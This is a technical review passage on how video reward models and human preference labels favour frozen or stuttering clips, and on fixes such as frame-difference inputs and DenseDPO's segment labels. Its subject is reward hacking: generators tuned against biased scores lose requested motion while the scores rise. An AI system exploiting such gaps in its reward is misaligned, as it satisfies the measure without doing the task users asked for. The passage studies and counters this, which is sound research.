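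Ban and colleagues instead replaced the rigid model with one whose parts can move over time. This removes the built-in penalty on movement, but a weaker bias remains. Among clips from one untuned generator, those with less motion were somewhat easier to reconstruct, with a rank correlation of −0.27 between the amount of motion and reconstruction quality.

### Whether tuning gets there

Even if frozen clips provably score best, whether a tuned generator will produce them depends first on how often the base model makes something similar. Suppose the odds of a nearly still clip are 7.4 times higher in the ideal tuned model than in the base model, as in the earlier example with β at 0.1. If such clips make up 5 percent of the base model's output for a prompt, tuning raises their share to 28 percent. If they start at 40 percent, they end at 83 percent. Clips that the base model makes once in a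 million attempts would still be extremely rare after tuning.

Averaging scores over frames permits both still clips and shuffled frames, but stillness is the likelier result, partly because base models already tend to produce static scenes and hardly ever shuffle their frames. Ban and colleagues argue that the risk of stillness is greater for generators that make a video in chunks, each continuing from the frames before it. Once the early frames are still, later chunks can continue the same picture.

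Training may also easily lead a generator to produce flicker. Yuan and colleagues saw twitching shapes and jittering colours when they gave equal weight to the frames they scored. *Reward-Forcing* (2026) applied ImageReward, an image reward model, to randomly chosen frames and instead reports that its measure of motion fell by more than 10 percentage points. The two projects used different generators and different scorers, so their results don't show which difference mattered.

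The prompt can counteract the preference for still clips only if the score is computed on the clip as a whole. A frame average already includes the prompt in r(xₜ, c), and the proof holds for any prompt. For "a woman sprints along a beach", the highest-scoring frame is probably a crisp picture of her in mid-stride, and a clip that repeats it scores as high as that frame. Even for "a man opens a door and leaves", which no single frame can show, repeating the best frame scores at least as well as the full sequence.

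A text-alignment score for the whole clip can fall when the action is missing, as VideoAlign's did when Li and colleagues froze edited videos. *EgoForge* (2026) presents a generator of first-person video that works towards a goal image, and reports a test of the shortcut of showing the goal image throughout the clip. This clip scored 0.82 for matching the goal, but only 0.21 for a sensible order of events and 0.30 for consistency with the surroundings. Its total of 0.44 was well below the median of 0.68 for the generator's ordinary clips.

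Such terms prevent freezing only if they are weighted heavily enough. If freezing a clip raises its quality score by 0.3 and lowers its text alignment by 0.4, the moving version scores higher when the two are weighted equally, but the frozen one scores higher when quality counts twice. Partial slowing is harder to prevent, because a clip that shows a sprinter jogging may lose very little text alignment while still gaining consistency.

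The method of optimization matters too. Li and colleagues generated several edits of the same video and kept the one with the highest composite score, the same score that had favoured clips with repeated frames. They saw no comparable loss of motion, since the candidates were ordinary outputs that didn't resemble the deliberately frozen clips. Training with a reward gradient can go further, because it changes the generator itself and can lead it in small steps to clips that it would not have made before. But this training doesn't always reduce movement, which rose in one of the two editing systems that Li and colleagues tuned with this score.

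## Tests that remove motion from a finished clip

Algebra can identify the clips that maximise a formula, but nobody can work out on paper which clip a learned reward model with billions of weights would score highest. Researchers therefore test these models by removing motion from a finished clip and scoring both versions. Freezing the clip on one frame isolates the effect of motion slightly less well, because it can also remove a defect that appears only in other frames.

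### A ladder of four versions

Li and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this kind in their study of video editing. An editing model receives a source video and an instruction, such as turning a walker's jacket red, and returns an altered video. The source shows how the person moved, and a new jacket is no reason to stop walking, so lost motion is easy to recognise as a fault. From each edited clip they made three stilled versions of the same length:

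- hold-2, which keeps every second frame and shows it twice
- hold-4, which keeps every fourth frame and shows it four times
- frozen, which shows the first frame throughout

Holding frames makes movement jerky but doesn't slow it on average. If a hand moves 10 pixels per frame in the original clip, the hand in hold-2 stays still for one frame and then jumps 20 pixels, so it reaches the same place at about the same time. Only the frozen version removes all movement.

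The main test used 120 edits, 15 from each of eight editing models, taken from VE-Bench, a public set of edited videos with human quality ratings. For each scorer, Li and colleagues counted how often a stilled version got the highest score of the four versions. A scorer that ranked them at random would put a stilled version first 75 percent of the time, because three of the four are stilled. With 120 edits, that figure could fall anywhere between about 67 and 83 percent by chance. In the direct comparisons with the original, random choice gives 50 percent.

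| Scorer | A stilled version ranks first | Original beats hold-2 | Original beats frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Composite score | 97% | 6% | 1% |
| Composite without consistency terms | 62% | – | – |
| VideoScore | 80% | 58% | 50% |
| VideoAlign, total | 76% | 35% | 43% |
| VideoAlign, motion quality | 98% | 11% | 7% |
| VideoAlign, text alignment | 22% | – | – |

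The composite score combines how well the edit follows the instruction, how closely it resembles the source, and how consistent it is over time. It ranked a stilled version first for at least 93 percent of the edits from each of the eight editing models. Most of the bias comes from the consistency terms. Without them the rate falls to 62 percent, which is below chance, so the remaining terms slightly favour the original. On edits by another system, UniVideo, removing the consistency terms lowered the rate only from 100 to 83 percent.

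Even mild holding raises the consistency scores. The average similarity of neighbouring frames was 0.869 in the original edits, 0.919 in hold-2, 0.950 in hold-4 and 1.000 in the frozen clips. About half of the neighbouring pairs in hold-2 are identical and score 1, so the other half must average about 0.84. The jumps between held frames are less consistent than an ordinary step in the original, but the identical pairs raise the average by more than the jumps lower it. *Generative Action Tell-Tales*, a 2025 paper on human motion in generated video, found a similar weakness in a learned smoothness score. Shuffling or reversing frames made the score worse, but copying frames didn't, because identical neighbours hardly differ in their features.

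VideoAlign's total of 76 percent is almost exactly what random ranking would give, but two of its component scores have strong biases in opposite directions. Freezing a clip raised the average motion-quality score from −0.65 to −0.13 and lowered the average text-alignment score from −0.17 to −0.76. The total, which is the sum of these two scores and visual quality, hardly changed (−1.54 to −1.51). A developer who gave text alignment less weight, perhaps to get cleaner pictures, would turn a roughly neutral reward into one that favours frozen clips. Mild holding lowered text alignment less than freezing did, and even without that change in weights, hold-2 beat the original on VideoAlign's total in about two thirds of cases.

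The rise in motion quality is odd because Liu and colleagues' annotation guidelines for this score listed clear movement and the avoidance of still scenes as well as stability between frames. A frozen clip is perfectly stable but has no movement, so these criteria conflict. The network learned how to weigh them from pairs of ordinary generated clips, which probably included few that were completely still.

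A general-purpose model did better on frozen clips, but it also failed to rate mildly held clips below the originals on average. Li and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to rate the UniVideo versions from 1 to 7. It gave the frozen clip the lowest rating for every source video, with an average of 3.71. The original and hold-4 both averaged 5.29, and hold-2 averaged 5.38.

### What viewers preferred

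A scoring bias matters less if viewers share it, so Li and colleagues showed some of these comparisons to 25 people recruited online. The raters cast 500 votes on 100 pairs made from 30 source videos. They saw the editing instruction above the two clips and chose the clip that followed it better.

Raters preferred the original to hold-2 in 96 percent of votes and to hold-4 in 98 percent. They preferred it in every vote to a version with coherent motion taken from an unrelated video. In a control that compared two genuine edits, the first got 62 percent of the votes, which is consistent with an even split.

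On the 90 pairs with altered motion, VideoAlign's motion-quality score agreed with the majority of raters in 23 percent of cases, the composite in 32 percent, VideoScore in 46 percent and VideoAlign's total in 53 percent. Random guessing would agree in about 50 percent.

The vote is lopsided enough to conclude that viewers dislike stuttering copies. How they would judge a smooth loss of motion is still unknown, because the clips with less motion were all held versions, and raters probably reacted to the jerking rather than the reduced motion. The scored pairs included no frozen or slow-motion clips. Only 10 of the 30 source videos came from VE-Bench, and the rest came from an internal editing model, so the human check also covers only a small part of the benchmark behind the table.

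Standard validation would not have revealed the problem. On the original VE-Bench edits, the composite had a rank correlation of 0.55 with human quality ratings, the second highest of the scorers in the study. The amount of motion in those edits was almost uncorrelated with the ratings (−0.09). A scorer's results can therefore correlate fairly well with human ratings of ordinary edits even if it ranks a stuttering copy above nearly all of them.

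### Why mild holding can go unnoticed

A reward model might be insensitive to holding because it gives motion little weight, or because its internal features barely reflect the difference. Li and colleagues examined this by training a probe, a simple classifier, on the internal features of their own reward model, a 32-billion-parameter network trained on human ratings of edits. For each test video, they trained the probe on all the other videos and then tested whether it could distinguish the original from one stilled version.

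The probe identified frozen clips with 96.2 percent accuracy. Its accuracy was 52.9 percent for both hold-2 and hold-4 clips, with a margin of error that includes 50. The average features of original and frozen clips were almost 14 times as far apart as those of original and hold-2 clips. Further training on stilled versions made the model score the original above the frozen clip more often (73 percent of the time, up from 57), but the rate for hold-2 stayed at 47 percent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a more complex classifier or different training data might reveal a difference that this probe missed.

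One likely reason is that many video reward models use only a few frames. *IsoVRBench*, by a different group also cited as Li and colleagues, lists how many frames each model samples from an 81-frame clip lasting about five seconds. VideoAlign samples 10, or about one in eight. If every second frame is replaced with a copy of the one before it, each sampled frame is at most one frame behind the original, so the model receives almost the same pictures as before.

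*IsoVRBench* shows this with a harsher version of the test. It keeps only 8 to 12 frames of a text-to-video clip and holds each until the next, so every picture stays on screen for roughly half a second. VideoAlign's motion-quality score was higher for the original in about 58 percent of pairs when it received four frames, 71.6 percent with its usual 10, and 82.3 percent at its best setting. Human raters chose the original in 93 percent.

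Sparse sampling can't be the whole explanation. Version 1.1 of VideoScore, a 2024 scorer, takes 48 frames, more than half the clip, and still scored the original higher in only 34.9 percent of these pairs. Sparse sampling also doesn't explain VideoAlign's result on the edits. If VideoAlign had received practically the same frames from both versions, its motion-quality score should have favored each about equally often, but it favored hold-2 89 percent of the time.

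Training data can fix the harsher case, half-second holds, without any change to the network. *IsoVRBench* describes two reward models with VideoAlign's design, trained on 160,000 constructed pairs, an eighth of which had held frames. Both models scored the original higher in at least 99 percent of held pairs from new prompts. But half-second holds are visible even at two frames per second, so this doesn't show that more data would have been enough for hold-2.

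### Static copies of text-to-video clips

The editing results might not carry over to text-to-video generation, where there is no source video and the prompt describes the whole scene. Wu and colleagues ran a test in that setting while developing DenseDPO, a training method that uses pairs with similar motion. They took 10,000 generated five-second clips, made static copies by repeating a single frame, and compared each copy with its original under two reward models. They did this with four different frames.

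| Frame repeated | Static copy wins with VisionReward | Static copy wins with VideoAlign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.63% | 20.33% |
| 24 | 68.28% | 17.76% |
| 48 | 69.84% | 17.72% |
| 96 | 69.06% | 17.91% |

VisionReward, a reward model that combines 64 checks of a video into one score, favoured the static copy over the moving clip by more than two to one. The choice of frame made little difference. VideoAlign favoured the moving clip about four times out of five.

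Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two models combine their scores. VideoAlign gives its three scores equal weight. VisionReward's developers fitted the weights to people's overall choices between videos, and their own analysis found that those choices correlated negatively with object movement and positively with smoothness. In this account, people tended to choose clips with less motion, perhaps because those had fewer defects, and the fitted weights penalized motion as a result. Wu and colleagues suggest predicting each quality separately instead of an overall preference, but they call their analysis preliminary.

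Separate scores are not enough by themselves, as VideoAlign's motion-quality score on the edits shows. Equal weights are not enough either. VideoAlign's weights were also equal in the editing study, but the original scored higher than the frozen version in only 43 percent of cases there, compared with about 80 percent here.

The prompts may explain the difference. Wu and colleagues had used GPT-4o to select prompts that describe meaningful action, so a static copy plainly contradicts its prompt and should lose a lot of text alignment. An instruction to change a jacket doesn't mention walking, so a frozen clip can still match it. The clips may also matter. If the edits flickered more than the text-to-video clips, freezing them would remove more defects and raise their visual and motion quality scores more. Comparing VideoAlign's three scores for the same clips under prompts with and without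 action would separate these causes, but neither study reports that comparison.

*IsoVRBench* counts ties as errors, which can make a model that misses stutter look as if it prefers it. On the benchmark's held clips, VisionReward scored the original higher in only 31.7 percent of pairs, but it gave both clips identical scores in about 44 percent. In the remaining pairs, it scored the original higher 56.9 percent of the time. This pattern fits a failure to detect stutter better than a preference for it. In the test by Wu and colleagues, however, VisionReward did prefer fully static copies.

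### Tuning against the same scores

A scoring bias does harm only if optimization exploits it. Li and colleagues tried three ways of optimizing an edit, each able to change the result more than the last.

The weakest method was best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of several edits. It caused no comparable loss of motion, although this result covers only the UniVideo candidates sampled.

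The next method adjusted the starting noise of a single edit and left the generator unchanged. Li and colleagues spent 40 steps matching the edit's appearance to a reference. Over the next 80 steps, they raised the composite score while capping its appearance terms, so only the consistency terms could add to the reward. Motion fell by 55 percent. A separate measure of agreement with the instruction rose from 0.61 to 0.72 over the same steps, so a developer tracking only that measure would have seen an improvement. The setup was designed to isolate the effect of the consistency terms, and it probably exaggerates their effect in ordinary tuning.

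The third method was reward-gradient tuning, which changed the generator's weights by passing the gradient back through the last denoising step. Li and colleagues ran the procedure separately for each source video. They tried several rewards on two systems:

| Reward | Change in motion, UniVideo | Change in motion, CogVideoX-2b |
|---|---|---|
| Composite score | −61% | +19% |
| VideoScore's temporal consistency | −21% | −42% |
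| RAFT-flow reward | −35% | −88% |
| Repaired reward model | +1% | +9% |

The 61 percent fall applies only to the UniVideo edits that had genuine motion to begin with. The average fall over all the UniVideo edits was 28 percent. Restricting the analysis is reasonable, since a still clip has no motion to lose, but the subset seems to have been tiny. Li and colleagues report that the repaired reward preserved motion better than the composite on every video in the subset, with a p-value of 0.016. Six wins out of six would give that value, because (1/2)⁶ is about 0.016. The CogVideoX-2b column covers eight videos.

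Motion rose by 19 percent on CogVideoX-2b, so a reward biased towards stillness does not always produce stillness. Reward gradients follow the local slope of the score from the generator's starting point. If improving the appearance terms offered a larger gain there and happened to add movement, motion could rise even though a frozen clip would have scored higher. This explanation is a guess, and the extra movement could also be a defect, since the study measured it as optical flow. Li and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on the combination of reward and system.

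Under the RAFT-flow reward, motion fell in all eight CogVideoX-2b videos, by 88 percent on average. This fits a reward for low warping error, which the study also computes with RAFT and which a frozen clip minimises. The name is misleading because it sounds like a reward for movement, and the result should not count as evidence that rewarding a generator for optical flow makes its videos stiller.

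In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues rewarded movement explicitly by adding a term to their original reward model for how well the edit's optical flow matched the source video's. Motion then rose by 52 percent when they optimized the starting noise and by 12 percent when they tuned UniVideo. With this term, the reward model wrongly ranked a stilled version first in 31 percent of cases, down from 51 percent.

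### A reward model that receives frame differences

The probe had detected very little trace of mild holding in their reward model's features, so Li and colleagues supplied that information directly. They started from the same 32-billion-parameter model, which had been trained on about 7,700 edits rated by around six people each, and made three changes.

The first was a new input. For each pair of neighbouring frames, the model now also receives the difference

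Δₜ = tanh(xₜ₊₁ − xₜ)

where xₜ is frame t of the edited video. The tanh function leaves small differences almost unchanged and levels off for large ones, so a sudden flash can't swamp the signal. In a hold-2 clip every second difference is exactly zero, which makes the stutter very easy to detect. The model merges these differences with its ordinary picture features at an early layer, and the later layers can then use both.

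The second change was training on two kinds of bad example. The first was the stilled versions, each paired with its original, and the Bradley-Terry loss trained the model to score the original higher. Training on these pairs alone could teach the model to score any added movement higher, so Li and colleagues also included clips with fake motion. They made these by shifting every frame by a random amount of up to 6 pixels in each direction and rotating it by up to 2 degrees. The shaken clips change a lot from frame to frame, and the model was trained to score them below the originals too.

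The third was a distillation anchor, which kept the new reward model's scores on ordinary edits correlated with those of a frozen copy of the old model. Most anchors in preference tuning restrain the generator, but this one restrains the reward model. Without it, training on stilled and shaking clips could leave the model able to detect motion but no longer able to judge the quality of an edit.

The complete loss is a weighted sum:

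loss = λ₁·(stilled pairs) + λ₂·(fake-motion pairs) + λ₃·(distillation anchor)

Li and colleagues then removed each component in turn:

| Version | Original beats hold-2 | Original beats fake motion | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 100% | 100% | 0.57 |
| No frame differences | 47% | 67% | 0.56 |
| No fake-motion examples | 100% | 53% | 0.49 |
| No distillation anchor | 87% | 100% | 0.40 |

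Removing each component causes a different problem. Without the frame differences, the same training produces a model that performs at about chance on mild holding. Without the fake-motion examples, the model detects holding perfectly but scores random shaking about the same as real movement. Removing the anchor reduces agreement with human ratings the most. On the VE-Bench ladder, the complete model scored the original highest in every case.

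Perfect scores on held clips could mean the model had only learned to detect duplicate frames, so the tests with other alterations are more informative. The model scored the original higher in 91 percent of cases when the middle 40 percent of the clip was frozen, and in all cases with short freezes at random points. The most useful variant slowed the clip to a fifth of its speed by blending neighbouring frames, which leaves no duplicates. The model scored the original higher in 95 percent of those cases, compared with 34 percent for the composite and 11 percent for VideoAlign's motion-quality score. However, blending leaves faint double images, and the model may have responded to those instead of the slow movement.

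It was weaker against convincing false motion. In every vote, raters had rejected the clips with motion borrowed from another video, but it agreed with the majority in only 77 percent of those pairs. Random shaking is a crude form of false motion, and a generator under optimization pressure could learn more convincing forms.

In the tuning runs, the repaired reward kept motion close to its starting level on both systems. On UniVideo, however, measured agreement with the instruction didn't improve, whereas it had risen by 0.05 under the composite. Motion would also stay constant if tuning barely changed the generator. A human comparison of edits from before and after tuning would show whether the repaired reward improved them or only avoided reducing their motion.

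*SPAR* (2026) uses frozen copies in a different way, as part of the reward itself. *SPAR* relies on a world model, here a network that predicts how a video will continue. It repeats the first and middle frames of each generated clip to make two static clips, and then calculates

reward = (average prediction error on the static clips) − (average prediction error on the generated clip)

This correction adjusts for scenery that is easy or hard to predict. But a completely frozen clip is identical to its static copies, so its reward is zero. A moving clip scores higher only if the world model predicts it better than it predicts that clip's static copies. If the static copies are easier to predict, the frozen clip still gets the higher reward.

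### Held clips and naturally calm clips

A generator that has lost motion usually still makes each frame a little different instead of repeating frames. It might produce a dancer who sways slightly, with every limb intact. Such a clip differs from a lively one in much more than timing, and most importantly it tends to have fewer defects. A copy made by holding frames keeps the original's defects, such as mangled hands, so the ladder removes the trade-off between motion and defects that leads raters and reward models to favor calm clips. A reward model could therefore pass every test on the ladder and still score the calm dancer higher because her hands are correctly formed.

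A scorer can rate stilled copies higher without rating calmer clips higher in general. Across the original VE-Bench edits, VideoAlign's motion-quality score had a slight positive correlation with the amount of motion (0.15), even though hold-2 scored higher than the original 89 percent of the time. For the composite score, the correlation was −0.32, so it tended to be higher for calmer edits, but much less reliably than for stilled copies. These correlations compare edits of different videos, so differences in content affect them too.

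The tuning method determines which of the two results matters more. GRPO and DPO learn from clips that a generator has made, so what they reinforce depends on the ranking of natural clips. A high score for an artificially frozen clip is a more direct sign of risk in tuning with reward gradients, which isn't limited to clips the generator has made.

A closer test would compare natural clips from the same prompt that differ in amount of motion but have equally few defects. Such pairs are hard to find because generators make more mistakes when there is more motion. Editing also has the advantage that the source video shows how much motion is right. On VE-Bench, human ratings correlated at 0.40 with how well an edit's motion matched its source, and at −0.09 with the amount of motion alone. The repaired reward model takes the source video as an input, so developers of text-to-video generators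 can't use it unchanged. They would have to judge the right amount of motion from the prompt.

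## What people choose when they compare generated videos

Calm clips tend to have fewer visible defects than lively ones, so a rater who picks the calm clip may like stillness or may only dislike defects such as mangled hands. The preference label is the same either way, and a generator tuned on such labels can lose motion.

### Calm clips can win without a taste for calm

Suppose a generator makes both lively and calm clips for the same prompts, and 70 percent of the lively clips and 20 percent of the calm ones show an artifact. Raters follow a simple rule: if exactly one of the two clips is clean, they pick it, and otherwise they toss a coin. When a lively clip meets a calm one, there are three possibilities:

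- only the calm clip is clean: 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 percent of pairs
- only the lively clip is clean: 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 percent
- both are clean or both are flawed: the remaining 38 percent

The coin gives the calm clip half of the last group, so it wins 56 + 19 = 75 percent of the time, although no rater cares about motion at all. With artifact rates L for lively clips and C for calm ones, the general result is

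P(calm clip wins) = ½ + (L − C)/2

Raters could prefer movement and still produce labels that favour calmer clips. If every rater chose the livelier clip whenever the two were equally clean, the calmer clip would still win 56 percent of these pairs.

Many projects let raters call a tie and then discard the tied pairs, which makes the bias worse. If raters called a tie wherever they would otherwise have chosen at random, the calm clip would win 56 of every 62 remaining pairs, or 90 percent. Discarding ties would also limit how much better generators reduce the bias. If the artifact rates fell to 20 and 5 percent, the calm clip's share would drop to 57.5 percent with random choices, but only to 83 percent with ties discarded.

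The same raters would reject the stilled copies that Li and colleagues showed to people, because the copies are no cleaner than the originals and introduce jerking.

### How closely real raters follow the rule

The best evidence on how often people agree about which generated video is better comes from *TasteRoute* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a project about choosing between video generators. Nine annotators, five of them professional video creators, first checked each clip for faults and then ranked clips made for the same request. This gave 19,338 cases in which two annotators each picked a winner from the same pair. When either annotator had rejected one of the clips as unacceptable, the two chose the same winner 83 to 85 percent of the time. When both clips were clean, they agreed in only 57 percent of text-to-video cases and 62 percent of image-to-video cases, compared with the 50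 percent expected by chance.

That is close to the rule, but raters who agree 57 percent of the time can share a stronger preference than that figure suggests. If a share p of raters favours one clip, two random raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.57 when p is about 0.69. The more popular of two clean clips could therefore get up to about 69 percent of the votes on average. Tam and colleagues did not measure the amount of motion, so the more popular clips could tend to be calmer, livelier, or neither.

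Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionReward*, come closest to measuring a preference about motion itself. They report how their reward model's yes-or-no answers about a clip correlate with people's choices between generated videos:

| Question | Correlation with human preference |
|---|---|
| Is the object's movement completely realistic? | 0.338 |
| Is the smoothness of the movement very good? | 0.263 |
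| Is the object's motion highly dynamic? | −0.079 |
| Is the object's motion not static? | −0.014 |
| Is the camera motion highly dynamic? | −0.054 |

The quality of motion mattered far more than the amount. The correlation for highly dynamic motion is negative, as the artifact explanation predicts, but small, at −0.079. If half the clips were highly dynamic and the correlation compares the two clips in each pair, the calmer clip won about 56 percent of pairs with one highly dynamic clip, compared with 75 percent under the invented artifact rates above.

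The weights that Xu and colleagues fitted to these choices give a hint about the cause. Each weight estimates what one answer adds when the others stay the same, whereas a raw correlation mixes the effect of motion with that of everything that accompanies it. Highly dynamic camera motion has a negative raw correlation but a positive weight of 0.112, so raters seem to have slightly favoured clips with a lot of camera movement once steadiness, realism and detail are accounted for. The four questions about object motion all have a weight of zero, which is harder to interpret because the fitting procedure replaces every negative weight with zero. Raters may have been indifferent to the amount of object motion, or they may have disliked it.

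Setting VisionReward's negative weights to zero also weakens Wu and colleagues' explanation that it scores static copies higher because its weights are biased against motion. Without negative weights, VisionReward cannot subtract points for movement. It can still score a static copy higher because several of its larger weights reward stable image quality and shapes that hold together throughout the clip, and a frozen clip does well on both.

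### Two early reports of lost motion

Wu and colleagues cite two earlier projects in which DPO reduced motion. Both projects used automatic scores to pick the winning videos, so neither shows the effect of human labels.

In one experiment, Xu and colleagues generated four clips for each of about 22,000 prompts with the generator CogVideoX-2b and used VisionReward to pick around 9,400 pairs in which one clip was at least as good as the other on every dimension. After DPO, the generator's score for dynamics fell from 0.047 to 0.036. In another comparison, it fell from 0.053 to 0.034 with ordinary pair selection and to 0.042 with the stricter rule. With the published weights, however, this score can reflect only camera movement, because the questions about object motion have zero weight.

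The other project is by Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *VideoDPO*, a different group from the one that built VideoAlign. They labeled pairs with a combination of automatic scores for picture quality, change over time and match to the prompt, then tuned three generators:

| Generator | Dynamic degree before | Dynamic degree after |
|---|---|---|
| VideoCrafter2 | 42.50 | 32.64 |
| T2V-Turbo | 27.78 | 29.86 |
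| CogVideo | 31.25 | 38.89 |

Later papers quote the fall in motion on VideoCrafter2, but motion rose on the other two models. The fall may also be partly a measurement artifact, because the starting value of 42.50 percent probably came from a separate run, perhaps with different generation settings. That value is exactly 153 out of 360 clips, the total under VBench's official protocol of five clips for each of its 72 dynamic-degree prompts. The other five values in the table each match a whole number of clips out of 144, or two per prompt, but 42.50 percent does not.

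The smoothness scores for VideoCrafter2 are suspect for the same reason. They drop from 97.73 to 92.18, a very large change for this measure. If 92.18 is a rescaled VBench score, the raw value is about 97.5, and smoothness hardly changed.

### What ordinary DPO did with human labels

Wu and colleagues provide much better evidence, because they had people label their video pairs and ran the same tests on every version of the generator. They started with their own text-to-video model and about 55,000 real videos whose captions describe challenging movement, such as a skateboarder's jump or a spinning kick. For ordinary DPO, they used 30,000 of the captions as prompts and generated two five-second clips for each from independent noise. Two people labeled each pair, and a reviewer corrected errors. After removing ties, the researchers had about 10,000 pairs.

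The labelers were told to consider text alignment, visual quality and temporal consistency. The amount of motion was not on the list, although leaving out a jump described in the prompt should have counted against a video's text alignment.

Wu and colleagues tested the tuned models on two sets of prompts that ask for movement, VideoJAM-bench (128 prompts) and their own MotionBench (419 prompts).

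| Version | Dynamic degree, MotionBench | Dynamic degree, VideoJAM-bench | Imaging quality, MotionBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 83.69 | 84.16 | 56.26 |
| Ordinary DPO | 72.55 | 80.25 | 61.20 |
| Matched pairs, one label per clip | 79.95 | 84.69 | 59.84 |
| Matched pairs, one label per second (DenseDPO) | 84.73 | 85.38 | 61.52 |

Ordinary DPO improved picture quality but reduced motion. With five clips per prompt, the 11-point fall on MotionBench is far too large to be chance. The four-point fall on VideoJAM-bench is about as large as chance could produce, but VisionReward's motion score, as computed by Wu and colleagues, also fell there, from 0.680 to 0.535. The prompts in both benchmarks describe action, so the clips lost movement that the user had requested.

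Further training on the 55,000 real videos, without any comparisons, left dynamic degree nearly unchanged at 84.93 and 83.25, so extra training alone doesn't explain the loss.

Wu and colleagues blame the artifacts in lively clips, but they do not report how often the calmer clip won or how much winners and losers differed in optical flow. Their explanation is therefore an inference from what the generator learned.

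### Pairs with the same motion

The remedy begins with how the pairs are made. Wu and colleagues take a real video x and blend it with two different samples of random noise:

start of clip A = (1 − η)·x + η·ε₁

start of clip B = (1 − η)·x + η·ε₂

The generator then removes the noise from each. Setting η = 1 would give ordinary generation from pure noise, and η = 0 would return the real video. Wu and colleagues drew η between 0.65 and 0.8 for each pair. At η = 0.75, the generator skips the noisiest quarter of the process, where the broad motion takes shape, so both clips keep the real video's movement. They still differ in detail, so the skateboarder's fingers may fuse in one clip and the wheels may melt into the board in the other.

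Both clips in a pair must have the same noise level, η. When Wu and colleagues used different levels, the clip with less noise usually won. The training loss fell quickly, but the generated videos didn't improve. The researchers suspect the model had learned to recognise statistical traces of the noise level instead of what people liked.

With one label per clip, training on matched pairs recovered about two thirds of the motion lost on MotionBench and all of it on VideoJAM-bench, as measured by dynamic degree. On VisionReward's motion score, the trained model nearly matched the base model on MotionBench (0.839 against 0.840) but scored slightly lower on VideoJAM-bench (0.652 against 0.680). The two measures show the remaining loss on different benchmarks, so it is unclear how much motion was still missing.

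The recovery supports the idea that differences in motion between winners and losers caused the loss of motion. But it doesn't show why the calm clips won, because matching removes those differences whether raters dislike artifacts or like calm. Matching also changes the training material, since every clip in the matched pairs derives from a real video that Wu and colleagues selected for its movement. That alone may help a generator keep producing motion.

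### Why matched pairs made the pictures worse

Training on matched pairs gave lower imaging quality on MotionBench than ordinary DPO (59.84 versus 61.20) and slightly lower text alignment. In a human comparison on VideoJAM-bench, the version trained on matched pairs beat ordinary DPO on the amount of motion but lost on every other criterion.

One reason is that matched pairs contain less variety. Wu and colleagues found another in the DPO loss, which lowers the model's error on the winning clip and raises it on the losing one. In a matched pair, large areas of the two clips are nearly identical and look just like the real video. The two effects don't quite cancel in those areas, because a flaw such as a melted wheel also disturbs the model's predictions elsewhere in the losing clip, raising its error even where the picture is fine. The push away from the losing clip then outweighs the pull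 towards the winning one, and the model gets worse at producing realistic sky and pavement.

To check this, Wu and colleagues blurred a central patch covering about 6 percent of each of 5,195 real images and measured the errors of Flux, a public image generator. Its error was higher outside the patch than inside it, and the gap grew with the strength of the blur. This confirms the imbalance that the argument depends on, but only in still images with an artificial defect. The test included no DPO training, so it doesn't show how much of the lost quality came from this effect.

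### A label for every second

DenseDPO also divides each pair into one-second segments and labels each segment separately. Suppose clip A has a deformed hand in its second segment and clip B has a melting face in its fourth. Someone giving the pair a single label would have to call a tie or decide which fault is worse. If they picked a winner, training would reward that clip's fault along with the rest of the clip. With separate labels, B wins the second segment, A wins the fourth, and the others are ties. In more than 60 percent of the pairs, each clip won at least one segment.

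This works only because the clips are matched. If the clips were generated independently, the skateboarder might be in the air during the third second of one and still rolling towards the ramp in the other.

Let e_f(A) be the model's error on segment f of clip A, minus the base model's error on the same segment. The label l_f is 1 if A wins the segment, −1 if B wins it and 0 for a tie. Apart from a constant factor, the loss is

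loss = −log σ( −β · Σ_f l_f · [ e_f(A) − e_f(B) ] )

Tied segments drop out of the sum, which also removes some of the harmful push on areas that look equally good in both clips. More than 80 percent of pairs had a winner in at least one segment, compared with about a third when people judged whole clips.

DenseDPO reached a dynamic degree of 84.73 on MotionBench, slightly above the base model, and roughly matched ordinary DPO on the other measures. People who compared clips from DenseDPO and ordinary DPO also saw more motion in DenseDPO's and rated them about equal otherwise. DenseDPO needed 10,000 labeled pairs instead of 30,000, but labeling them second by second took about as much annotation time.

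In a control experiment, Wu and colleagues combined each pair's segment labels into one majority vote and trained on that. The results were almost the same as with ordinary whole-clip labels, so DenseDPO's advantage depends on the detail in the segment labels and did not come from raters being more careful with short segments. In a smaller test with 5,000 pairs, half-second segments performed about as well as one-second segments but required twice as much labeling, and two-second segments did worse.

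Matched pairs also limit what raters can judge, however fine the labels are. If both clips show the same jump, a rater can say which jump looks cleaner but not whether a higher or faster one would have suited the prompt better. DenseDPO can protect the motion a generator already has, but it provides little direct guidance on how much motion to produce. Wu and colleagues suggest making pairs from a shared starting image instead, which would let the movement vary more.

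### Letting a model apply the labels

Short segments also make it easier to replace the labelers with a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that takes both pictures and text. Wu and colleagues tested how often several models chose the same winner as people did:

| Labeler | Agreement on five-second clips | Agreement on one-second segments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT o3, vote over segments | 71% | 70% |
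| VisionReward | 62% | 72% |
| VideoAlign | 60% | 72% |
| GPT o3, whole clip at once | 53% | 70% |

GPT o3 was barely better than guessing when it judged whole clips. It did much better when it judged one-second segments and a majority vote decided the clip. Wu and colleagues told it in the prompt that the two videos had similar motion and asked only which had fewer artifacts. They had it judge each pair in both orders and counted a tie if the answers conflicted, which raised accuracy on segments by around 10 percent.

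They then tuned the generator on labels from different sources, always using pairs matched for motion. On VideoJAM-bench, VisionReward's motion score was 0.680 for the base model. It fell to 0.622 with whole-clip labels from VisionReward and to 0.621 with whole-clip labels from GPT o3. With segment labels, it was 0.672 using GPT o3's labels and 0.680 using human labels. The choice of labels can therefore still reduce motion when pairs are matched for it, perhaps because the two clips in a pair still differ somewhat in how much they move.

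GPT o3's segment labels came close to human labels on the other scores too, but they covered 55,000 pairs, compared with 10,000 for the human labels. Wu and colleagues also note that GPT o3 does not correctly interpret complex movements such as cartwheels, partly because one second is too short to show the whole movement.

### Giving calm winners less weight

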